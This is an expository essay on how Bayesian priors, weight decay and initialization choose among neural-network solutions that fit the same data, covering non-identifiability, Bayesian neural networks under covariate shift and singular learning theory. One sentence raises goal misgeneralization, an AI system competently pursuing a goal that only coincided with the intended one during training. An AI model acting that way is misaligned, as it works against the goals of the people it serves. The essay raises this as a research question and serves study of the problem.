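# How priors and regularizers select among solutions that fit the same data but behave differently

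## Priors, regularizers and models with more than one solution

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a family of probability distributions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that pick out one member of the family. Fitting the model means finding parameter values that make the observed data probable. Many models, most prominently neural networks, have more than one best setting of their parameters. Two networks with different parameters can match the same training data equally well and still give different answers on inputs unlike the ones in that data. A prior, a regularizer or an accident such as the random starting point of training can then determine which network training produces. A prior is a probability distribution over parameters that someone chooses before seeing the data, and a regularizer is a penalty that engineers add to the quantity they minimize in training.

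### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write w for all the parameters together. The prior p(w) describes how plausible each setting is before the data arrive. The likelihood p(data | w) is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data when its parameters are w. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) · p(w) / p(data)

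The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w, so the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood.

*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2010) describes an analysis of the probability that a contaminated chicken spreads its contamination in a household. In earlier models, this probability was between 1/3 and 2/3. The analysts translated that range into a Beta(8, 8) prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and 95% of its mass between 0.27 and 0.73. The two eights are hyperparameters, numbers that set the shape of the prior. Updating a Beta prior only requires adding the new counts, and this prior has the same weight as 16 earlier trials, 8 of them positive. Suppose the true rate is 0.2. After 10 trials with 2 transfers, the posterior mean is 10/26, or about 0.38. After 1,000 trials with 200 transfers, it is 208/1016, or about 0.205, and the prior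 has little effect.

### Why a penalty acts like a prior

Engineers who train a neural network rarely compute a posterior. They look for one setting of the weights (the network's parameters) with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training data, and they often add a penalty r(w) to it. To connect the two procedures, take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule, and then choose the prior p(w) to be proportional to exp(−r(w)):

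−log p(w | data) = −log p(data | w) − log p(w) + constant

−log p(w | data) = loss(w) + r(w) + constant

The second line holds whenever the loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the weights that minimize loss plus penalty also maximize the posterior. *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) credits this observation to David MacKay's 1992 work. The common losses are negative log-likelihoods, including squared error under Gaussian noise and cross-entropy in classification.

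The most common regularizer is weight decay, which adds γ‖w‖², a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If that prior has variance σ² in every direction, then γ = 1/(2σ²) (*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2020), so a narrower prior means a stronger penalty. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, instead gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, 2015).

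The derivation sums the loss over the n training examples, but training code often averages it. With an averaged loss, a fixed γ corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(2γn), which shrinks as the dataset grows. If an engineer keeps γ constant while collecting more data, the implied prior tightens at the same rate as the evidence accumulates, so its influence does not fade.

Weight decay can be called a prior even if nobody believes it. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, points out that a single weight in a neural network has no concrete meaning, because many different weight settings produce the same model. Nobody therefore has background knowledge about the weight's value. Watanabe treats the prior as part of the model, with hyperparameters that practitioners tune until the model predicts well.

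The correspondence also covers only the peak of the posterior, and the peak's location depends on how the parameters are written. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) discusses this standing criticism. With a flat prior and 2 transfers in 10 trials, the posterior for the contamination rate peaks at 0.20. If the rate is rewritten as log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), the same posterior peaks at a rate of 0.25. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) shows that the most probable weights do not in general compute the most probable function. When many weight settings compute the same function, their probabilities add up, so that function can be more probable than the one computed by the single most probable setting.

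### Three ways for solutions to tie

Statisticians call a model non-identifiable if two different parameter values give the same distribution of data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call such values observationally equivalent. When several solutions for a neural network fit the data equally well, it helps to ask on which inputs they agree.

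Some solutions are duplicates, meaning that they compute the same function on every input. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a number from the input, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the sum unchanged. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Duplicates can also form continuous families. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives this case in matrix form.

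Other solutions agree on the training distribution but differ on inputs that it does not produce. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The researchers trained a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, and the loss places no constraint on what the model writes after it. On prompts of this sort, the model still completed the string with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on these prompts differed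 widely, so fitting the data well does not explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the features of the architecture and training procedure that favour some solutions over others. They liken these biases to a prior over models, using "prior" in a looser sense than a probability distribution over parameters.

The same ambiguity occurs in a model with two parameters. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days fits as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days, since both give 0.3. In the simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well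 predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the loss), the starting value of D determined the forecast. Epidemiologists who advise governments deal with this by adding outside knowledge, for example about how long patients carry the virus, as an informative prior does.

Finally, solutions can agree on the finite training sample and differ on fresh data from the same source. Levine recounts work by Zhang and colleagues showing that large networks reach zero training error even when the labels are pure noise, and that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 1,000 points with 10 coordinates each, 2,010 parameters are enough. A network that has memorized the answers can therefore fit the sample as perfectly as one that has learned the real pattern.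 A held-out test from the training distribution exposes the memorizing network, but it can't distinguish two solutions that differ only off-distribution. The memorizing network is outside the solution set, the set of parameters with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, although the training sample alone can't show this.

### Why priors usually wash out

In the chicken example the data overwhelmed the prior, and textbook theory makes that the normal case. Compare two parameter settings w₁ and w₂. Bayes' rule gives

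log posterior odds = log prior odds + difference in log-likelihood

The first term on the right does not depend on the number of examples. The second is a sum over examples, and each example adds Δ to it on average, where Δ is the gap in expected loss between the two settings. If Δ is 0.01, roughly 1,000 examples cancel a prior advantage of 22,000 to 1 (about e¹⁰).

This rules out settings that fit worse. A second effect makes the prior matter little among settings close to the best one. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) states a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem which assumes that a single parameter value fits best, that the expected log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction from it, and that the prior is continuous nearby. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian whose width shrinks like 1/√n. Any smooth prior is almost constant over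 such a narrow region, and a constant factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The prior must still put some mass around the best value, as *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) explains, because no amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero. The argument also gets harder with many parameters. The region must be large enough to hold nearly all of the posterior and small enough for the prior to be almost constant on it, and *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains that these two requirements become harder to satisfy together as the dimension grows.

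Neural networks violate the first assumption because they have no single best parameter value. Swapping neurons only produces separate copies of the same narrow Gaussian, which would be a minor problem by itself. The continuous families are a more serious problem because the loss is flat along them, so the curvature assumption fails too. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that in feedforward networks with ReLU neurons (which output zero for any negative input), the curvature vanishes in some direction at every parameter setting that reproduces the true distribution. The Gaussian approximation therefore doesn't apply. The posterior spreads out along the solution set, where Δ is exactly zero, so the prior odds between two points there don't change however large n becomes. A comparison of whole regions also depends on the volume around each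 solution, which the learning coefficient measures.

In practice Δ is often tiny but not zero, because few strings are impossible in real text but some are extremely rare. Reizinger and colleagues studied an idealized training distribution capable of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They proved that, for any tolerance ε, another distribution lies within ε of it in expected loss but gets the answer wrong on sufficiently long prompts. Such prompts are so improbable that errors on them add almost nothing to the expected loss. If ε is one millionth, it takes something like ten million examples to overcome the prior advantage of 22,000 to 1. A prior whose influence disappears in theory can therefore still determine what a model does on rare inputs at any realistic amount of data.

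### Where the choice affects behaviour

When two settings of the weights compute the same function, a prior can favour one over the other without changing any prediction. But Reizinger and colleagues argue that such duplicates can behave differently under fine-tuning (further training on new data), because the way the weights encode a function can affect how it responds to gradient steps. They cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Training the larger model led to a different solution with the same pre-training loss, and the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. The experiment supports the argument but doesn't quite isolate the effect of the encoding, because models with equal loss may still compute different functions.

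For a model as it stands, selection matters only between solutions that compute different functions. If the solutions differ on new data from the training distribution, a prior or regularizer affects ordinary accuracy, and more training data gradually replaces it in selecting between them. More data from the same distribution never selects between solutions that differ only outside that distribution. Goal misgeneralization can result, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. It remains open whether a prior or regularizer can reliably determine which function training produces in these cases.

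The sharpest theorems on how priors select among solutions that fit equally well concern mixture models, which describe a population as several groups, each with its own distribution and its own share of the total. When such a model has more groups than the population, a surplus group does no harm if its share goes to zero or if it copies a real group. A hyperparameter of the prior on the shares determines which happens, and Watanabe describes the switch between them as a phase transition. But both outcomes give the same distribution of data, so the theorems are about duplicate solutions rather than solutions that behave differently.

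Some of this carries over directly to networks. Two solutions that differ only off-distribution have the same likelihood, as two duplicates do, and an exact posterior weighs both pairs by the same rule. The rest needs an argument, because the prior in a mixture acts directly on the shares that go to zero, whereas weight decay acts on millions of weights whose effect on unfamiliar inputs is mostly unknown. Gradient descent also stops at a single setting of the weights without computing a posterior.

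## When the data cannot decide between solutions

The data determine where the solution set lies, but within that set the posterior keeps the proportions of the prior, however many examples arrive.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, and x₁ and x₂ always have the same value x in the training data, perhaps because someone copied one spreadsheet column into another. The model's output is (w₁ + w₂)x, so the likelihood depends on the weights only through their sum, β. Enough data can determine β to any precision, but every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = β is still a solution.

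All points on this line give the same predictions on the training inputs, but their predictions differ on the new input (1, −1), where the model predicts w₁ − w₂. If β is 1, the weights (1, 0) predict 1, (0, 1) predict −1 and (5, −4) predict 9.

Suppose that the prior treats the weights as independent Gaussians with mean zero, and that w₁ has variance 9 and w₂ variance 1. The prior density along the line peaks where w₁²/18 + w₂²/2 is smallest. Substituting w₂ = β − w₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives w₁/9 = w₂, so w₁ = 0.9β and w₂ = 0.1β. The density along the line is Gaussian, which makes the peak the limiting posterior mean as well. Each weight keeps a variance of (9 × 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Because the sum can't change, an error in w₁ comes with an equal and opposite error in w₂, and their difference has variance 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Other priors give other answers:

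| Prior variances of w₁ and w₂ | Limiting posterior means | Mean prediction on (1, −1) | Variance of that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.9β and 0.1β | 0.8β | 3.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5β and 0.5β | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.1β and 0.9β | −0.8β | 3.6 |

More data of the same kind does not change any of this. If the inputs and the noise both have variance 1, the first prior gives the prediction a variance of 10 before any data arrive. The variance drops to about 3.66 after 10 examples and 3.6006 after 1,000, but never below 3.6. A single example at (1, −1) would then reduce it to 0.78.

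An engineer who minimizes loss plus penalty faces the same choice. The first prior corresponds to decaying w₂ nine times as strongly as w₁. Ordinary weight decay uses one coefficient γ for both weights, and it splits the sum equally for any γ above zero. (Depth changes which split the penalty favours, as a later section shows.)

### The general result

The example works because the weights contain a part that the data determine, β, and a part that they leave open, the position along the line. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, use the same division for a general model. In the notation used here, their formula is

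p(w | data) = ∫ p(w | φ) · p(φ | data) dφ

The reduced-form parameter φ is the feature of w that determines the distribution of the data. In the example, φ is β. The data revise the prior on φ but not the conditional prior p(w | φ), because the likelihood is the same for all values of w that share a φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa therefore call the prior on φ revisable and the conditional prior unrevisable.

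A proper prior, meaning one that integrates to one, always yields a posterior, even in a non-identifiable model. But Poirier (1998) had already pointed out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. With equal variances in the two-input model, w₁ − w₂ is one of these quantities, and its variance is 2 before and after the data.

With variances of 9 and 1, however, the data do change beliefs about w₁ − w₂. Its mean moves from 0 to 0.8β and its variance drops from 10 to 3.6, because this prior makes the difference correlate with the sum. Beliefs about w₁ − 9w₂ now stay the same, with a variance of 90 before and after the data. Florens and Simoni note more generally that if the prior links an unidentified parameter to an identified one, data about the second also shift beliefs about the first. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) likewise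 notes that non-identifiability doesn't automatically rule out learning. But the reliability of this learning depends on the link. In the example, the data supplied β, and the prior alone turned it into a forecast for (1, −1). A posterior much narrower than the prior is therefore not evidence that the data have determined how a model behaves off-distribution.

These results assume that the identified part can be separated from the rest. In *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, Jiang (2018) credits Poirier and Paul Gustafson with describing the limit in that case, and Moon and Schorfheide's *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012) with a rigorous proof. Jiang extends the result to models with no obvious separation, including models that specify only some averages of the data instead of a full likelihood. In the limit,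 the posterior puts no mass outside the identification region, which contains every parameter value compatible with the distribution of the data. Inside that region, the posterior depends on the prior.

Rounded data illustrate the theorem. Suppose a machine rounds waiting times down to whole hours, and the recorded times average 4.3 hours. Rounding down removes between 0 and 1 hour, so the true mean is between 4.3 and 5.3. More records make the 4.3 more precise, but the interval stays one hour wide. Under the simplest prior that Jiang considers, the limiting posterior is the prior on the true mean, restricted to this interval. A researcher who initially thinks a mean of 4.5 is twice as plausible as a mean of 5 will still think so after a million records. A few exact waiting times would help, and Jiang suggests using such data to build the prior for the rounded data.

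Jiang's theorem requires the identification region to have positive prior probability. A neural network's solution set usually has zero volume, so the theorem applies only in coordinates that separate what the data determine from what they don't, as β and w₁ − w₂ do. Without such coordinates, the volume around each solution also affects the posterior.

### Reporting every answer that fits

A posterior under partial identification can look more certain than the data justify. Moon and Schorfheide show that in large samples, a Bayesian credible set (the most probable region with, say, 90% of the posterior) leaves out part of the estimated identified set, the values that the data can't rule out. A frequentist confidence set extends beyond the edges of the estimated identified set. With a flat prior in the waiting-time example, a 90% credible interval covers only nine tenths of the hour between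 4.3 and 5.3 as the sample grows, and it excludes the rest only because of the prior. Moon and Schorfheide therefore recommend publishing the identified set and the conditional prior along with the credible set.

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep one prior on φ but replace the single conditional prior with every conditional prior that stays inside the identified set. Updating each combination produces a class of posteriors, which they summarize by the range of posterior means and by the lowest and highest probability of an event across the class. If the lowest probability of a negative effect is 60%, a negative effect has at least 60% probability under all of these conditional priors. When the identified set is convex, the range of posterior means converges to that set.

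For the two-input model, this method is unhelpful at first because the prediction on (1, −1) could be any number. If outside knowledge rules out negative weights, the prediction must lie between −β and β. The width of that range shows how much the earlier answer, 0.8β, depended on choosing variances of 9 and 1.

Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of how the economy responds to monetary policy. Economists often identify such models by assuming only the signs of certain responses, for example that a rise in interest rates does not raise prices. The sign assumptions alone had little identifying power, and the conventional Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa report 90% robust credible regions, which hold at least 90% of the probability under every conditional prior, and all of these regions included zero. Adding assumptions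 that some responses are exactly zero narrowed the estimated set and made the conventional results less sensitive to the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have exposed the same problem in several applications of such models.

The objection to considering all priors is that it throws away knowledge. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, point out that central banks and financial researchers often have good prior information, for example from historical data. They add that a prior on the unidentified parameter can't move the boundary of the identified set and only makes some areas inside it more likely than others. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, regard using one prior and using all priors as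 extremes that often represent a researcher's knowledge poorly. They propose a framework in between, which combines a probabilistic belief about the unidentified parameters with a set of priors.

Another option is to infer the identified set itself. The data do determine this set, so the prior on it matters less as data accumulate, and Liao and Simoni prove that their credible sets for it have the correct frequentist coverage in large samples. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend this approach to models of choices between discrete options, without binning continuous variables. They place a prior on the choice probabilities, which data can revise, and compute the identified set from them. The posterior then concentrates on the true set. It can also reveal a wrong model, because in that case the probability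 that no parameter value fits rises with more data.

Someone who has to act on a single number needs a rule for choosing one from the set. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a rule that minimizes the worst expected loss over all conditional priors, which equals the worst-case loss averaged over the posterior for φ. In the two-input model with non-negative weights and β = 1, a forecast of 0 for the input (1, −1) can be off by at most 1, and a forecast of 0.8 can be off by as much as 1.8. The rule therefore favours 0, at least when large errors in either direction are equally bad.

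### The same tie in Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network handles the problem conventionally, with a single prior. It averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by the posterior. In directions of weight space that the data do not constrain, the data do not revise the prior, so the prior directly affects this average.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated how Bayesian neural networks behave when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. They wanted to explain a strange earlier result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A Bayesian network had beaten a conventionally trained one by over 5 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional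 network.

The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are black in every image. If black pixels have the value zero, the first-layer weights for the corner pixels don't affect the likelihood, because the network always multiplies them by zero. If the prior makes these weights independent of the others, as the usual Gaussian prior does, their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise later makes the corner pixels nonzero, the network multiplies the new values by random draws from the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels receive noise with a standard deviation of 3, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.01. The input to a hidden neuron then shifts randomly, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.01 × 9) = 3.

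Izmailov and colleagues prove that whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, as x₁ − x₂ is in the two-input model, the posterior for each first-layer neuron equals the prior along the corresponding direction in weight space. Pixels that never change are a special case. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, the relevant weighted sums are over the pixels in a filter-sized patch.

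To test this, the researchers used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and a small convolutional network. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but expensive method that took hours on eight processors even at this size. Their baselines were a single best fit, meaning the posterior peak that ordinary training with weight decay approximates, and an ensemble of ten such fits. They trained on clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted versions and on related datasets. For the fully connected network on MNIST, with a Gaussian prior, the accuracies were:

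| Test images | Single best fit | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The pattern across corruptions supports the explanation. Noise breaks dependencies among pixels and does the most damage to Bayesian networks. Shifting an image sideways leaves the statistics of small patches intact, and the convolutional Bayesian network handled it well. Along the low-variance principal components of the training images (directions in which the images vary little), the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the best fit had weights near zero. Adding noise only along the 50 lowest-variance components hurt the posterior average but hardly affected the best fit.

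The result varies across datasets. Convolutional Bayesian networks trained on MNIST were almost 20 points worse than the best fit on photographs of house numbers, but those trained on CIFAR-10 beat it on STL-10, another set of natural photographs, though they still lost to the ensemble. Changing the shape of the prior did not solve the problem. The other priors tested, including Laplace and Student-t, all did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

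### Why the single best fit does better

Both methods start from the same prior, and in the two-input model they give the same prediction because the mean and the peak of a Gaussian coincide. The only difference is that averaging also correctly shows that the prediction is uncertain. In a neural network, the two predictions can differ because the network is nonlinear. Suppose that a weight the data don't constrain has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that its input changes from 0 to 1. The best fit sets the weight to zero, so a ReLU neuron with no other input still outputs zero. The average output over the posterior is about 0.4s, because the neuron keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The random contributions therefore don't cancel, and later layers process them further.

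The best fit is robust here because its predictions don't change along the unfamiliar direction. This behavior is correct for noise in the corner of an image, but nothing in the training data shows that. If x₁ alone causes y in the two-input model, the true answer on (1, −1) is β, but the best fit under equal prior variances predicts 0. Under prior variances of 9 and 1, the best fit's predictions do change along that direction, and it predicts 0.8β.

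This effect doesn't require a penalty. A weight that has no influence on the loss receives no gradient, so without weight decay it stays at its random starting value. Engineers usually start with small weights, and Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without a penalty were about as robust as regularized ones. Larger starting weights made the networks less robust to most corruptions. The starting weights can therefore act as the prior in directions the data don't constrain.

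### When a larger dataset helps

Some solutions fit the data equally well only because the sample is small. With 50 training images, many combinations of pixels that would vary in a larger sample happen to be constant. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the posterior average reached 53.4% accuracy with 50 images, against 66.4% for the best fit. With 100 images, the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 images both methods reached about 90%. The test images were ordinary digits, so the additional training data covered the pixel combinations that mattered for the test. Corner pixels are black in all 60,000 training images and would remain so in a larger dataset of the same kind.

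Larger datasets usually come with larger networks, though. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied what happens when both grow in proportion. They restricted the inner weights of a two-layer network to a finite list of candidates, which let them compute the posterior exactly. In one experiment, they constructed 1,000 candidates to have identical training error. Some predicted clearly different values at the same test point, giving the posterior several separate peaks. The spread of predictions did not shrink as the numbers of examples and inputs and the width of the network increased together.

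Here, unlike in the equal-inputs example, the test points came from the same distribution as the training inputs. The prior can therefore keep its influence on ordinary predictions too, if the network's freedom grows as fast as the data constrain it. The result depends on an artificial prior that puts all its mass on the constructed candidates. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill in the gaps between the peaks, but they expect that a prediction based on one good candidate would still understate the uncertainty.

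### Priors built for directions the data leave open

If the prior decides what happens in the unconstrained directions, one remedy is to choose it with those directions in mind. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along each principal component of the inputs, the prior variance is

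ασ² + ε

where σ² is the variance of the training inputs along that component. Weights stay free along directions in which the training inputs vary, and they stay close to zero along directions in which the inputs are constant.

In the two-input model, let the shared input have mean zero and variance 1. The inputs then have variance 2 along the direction (1, 1) and variance 0 along (1, −1). Under EmpCov with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the prediction on (1, −1) has mean 0 and variance 0.02, compared with 2 under the prior with equal variances of 1. The posterior average under EmpCov therefore behaves almost like the best fit.

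With EmpCov, the fully connected Bayesian network on MNIST and the convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became competitive with ensembles. For the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. It helped little with fog and changed brightness, and slightly reduced accuracy on images with an added stripe. Fog and brightness shift the average value of the whole image, and a convolutional filter passes on such a shift in proportion to the sum of its weights. Another prior, designed to pull this sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under fog and changed brightness but didn't help with Gaussian noise.

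Each prior thus helped with the kind of change its designers had in mind. In another of their experiments, the assumption behind EmpCov fails. They gave the MNIST training images ten extra pixels that perfectly indicated the correct digit, then tested without them. EmpCov lowered the accuracy of the fully connected Bayesian network from 90.8% to 87.0% and left the convolutional one at about 64%. The extra pixels varied a lot across the training images, so EmpCov gave the weights on them more freedom. The researchers describe a similar hypothetical case in which someone writes digits on different wallpapers. If the wallpaper varied far more than the digits, EmpCov would restrict the weights that matter for the task more than those that respond to wallpaper.

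EmpCov can't avoid this, because it depends only on the inputs. In the two-input model, the training inputs are the same whether x₁ or x₂ causes y, so EmpCov predicts 0 on (1, −1) in both cases, although the right answer is β in one and −β in the other. The labels don't distinguish the cases either, because β is the same in both.

An alternative is to state the prior in terms of the function instead of the weights. Suppose an engineer knows that x₂ should be irrelevant. The predictions on (1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ by 2w₂, should then be equal. Expecting this difference to be about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is the same as giving w₂ a prior variance of 0.01. If w₁ has variance 9, the mean prediction on (1, −1) becomes 0.998β. In larger networks, translating from functions to weights is much harder. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* approaches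 this by adjusting the prior on the weights until the functions it produces resemble draws from a Gaussian process, which is a prior defined directly on functions.

Knowledge about groups of examples can serve the same purpose. If an engineer can label some images in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, penalizing errors on those images reduces the prior density of weights that rely on the shortcut. Both methods require knowing in advance which inputs separate the acceptable solutions from the others. A smoothness prior does not by itself favour x₁ over x₂, because w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are equally smooth when the weights have the same size.

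## How the volume around a solution competes with the prior

In the two-input model, the loss is flat along the line of solutions w₁ + w₂ = β and rises at the same rate on either side of every point on it, so the posterior keeps the proportions of the prior along the line. In a neural network, most small changes to the weights at a solution A might leave the loss almost unchanged, while nearly every small change at a solution B raises it. The posterior probability of a region adds up the contributions of all the weight settings in it, so the region around A can have far more probability than the region around B, even if A and B fit the data equally well and have the same prior density. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how large this advantage is.

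### The learning coefficient

Let L(w) be the expected loss on the training distribution and w* a solution. The excess loss of any other setting is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). V(ε) is the prior probability of the settings near w* whose excess loss is below a tolerance ε. For small ε it follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and c is a constant. At some solutions there is also a logarithmic factor, (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary volume instead of prior probability. This gives the same exponent whenever the prior density near the solution is positive and finite.

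λ is easy to calculate when the excess loss is a sum of terms with one weight each. If a weight contributes w² to the excess loss, it must stay within √ε of zero, so it adds 1/2 to the exponent. A weight that contributes w⁴ must stay within ε^(1/4) and adds 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, interviews a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks. Murfet's example is a loss that depends on ten weights through a sum of only eight squares, which gives λ = 8/2 = 4.

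Solutions to the same problem can have different learning coefficients λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) discusses a tiny network with two weights, a and b, whose output can be b·a²·x². If the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to b²a⁴, and the solutions form a cross made up of the lines b = 0 and a = 0. The excess loss rises like b² away from the line b = 0, so λ is 1/2 there, and like a⁴ away from the line a = 0, where λ is 1/4.

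Lau and colleagues contrast the same loss surface with an ordinary bowl, a² + b², for which λ is 1. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is within a tolerance of 0.01 on about 53% of the square for the cross-shaped surface and 0.8% for the bowl. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the shares are 19% and 0.008%.

Exact values of λ are known for some larger models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for models that explain correlations among observed variables with a few hidden factors. With ten variables and three factors, λ is 18.5 if the data come from three factors, half the model's 37 effective parameters. If one factor is enough to produce the data, λ drops to 14.5.

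A smooth, reversible change of coordinates can stretch a neighbourhood and move the peak of the posterior, but it doesn't change the exponent λ.

### From volume to posterior odds

After n examples, the likelihood of a setting w relative to w* is roughly exp(−nK(w)). Settings with an excess loss far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the posterior, and settings far below 1/n count almost fully. The posterior weight of the region is therefore roughly the likelihood at w* times V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy of the region:

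F ≈ nL + λ log n

The full formula also contains a term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F). If A and B have the same loss, the nL terms cancel and leave

posterior odds of A over B ≈ constant × n^(Δλ)

where Δλ is the learning coefficient of B minus that of A. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes λ as the quantity that determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives with equal loss. The factor n^(Δλ) grows quickly:

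| Δλ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

The cancellation requires A and B to make the same predictions on the training inputs. If they only had the same expected loss, one would fit any given sample better by luck, and the difference in log-likelihood would typically grow like √n, which is faster than log n. Watanabe rules this out with a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, and notes that the free energy behaves differently when the condition fails.

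When the losses differ slightly, the better fit is eventually favored, but this can take many examples. Suppose B's expected loss is lower by one millionth per example, and A has a volume advantage of Δλ = 5. The two effects balance when n/1,000,000 = 5 log n, at about 92 million examples.

A prior can enter this comparison in four ways:

| Prior density near the solution | Contribution to the log odds | With more data |
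|---|---|---|
| Positive and finite | A constant | The volume term overtakes it |
| Zero or infinite on the solution set itself | A multiple of log n, through a change in λ | It keeps pace with the volume term |
| Zero in the whole neighbourhood | The solution is impossible | Nothing changes |
| Positive, but tightening as n grows | Proportional to n | It overtakes the volume term |

### A density that is positive at both solutions

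Suppose the prior density at B is 1,000 times the density at A, but A has the advantage in volume, with Δλ = 0.5. Ignoring other constants, the two effects cancel when n^0.5 = 1,000, which is at n = 1,000,000. With more data than that, A is more probable than B.

Such a density is almost constant in a small neighbourhood, so it can change c in the power law but not the exponent. Drton and colleagues state that when the prior is smooth and positive everywhere, its precise form has no further effect on the learning coefficient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise lists the prior among the lower-order terms of the free energy. Gaussian and Laplace priors of fixed width both fall into this category. The Laplace density qualifies despite its sharp peak at zero because the peak is finite.

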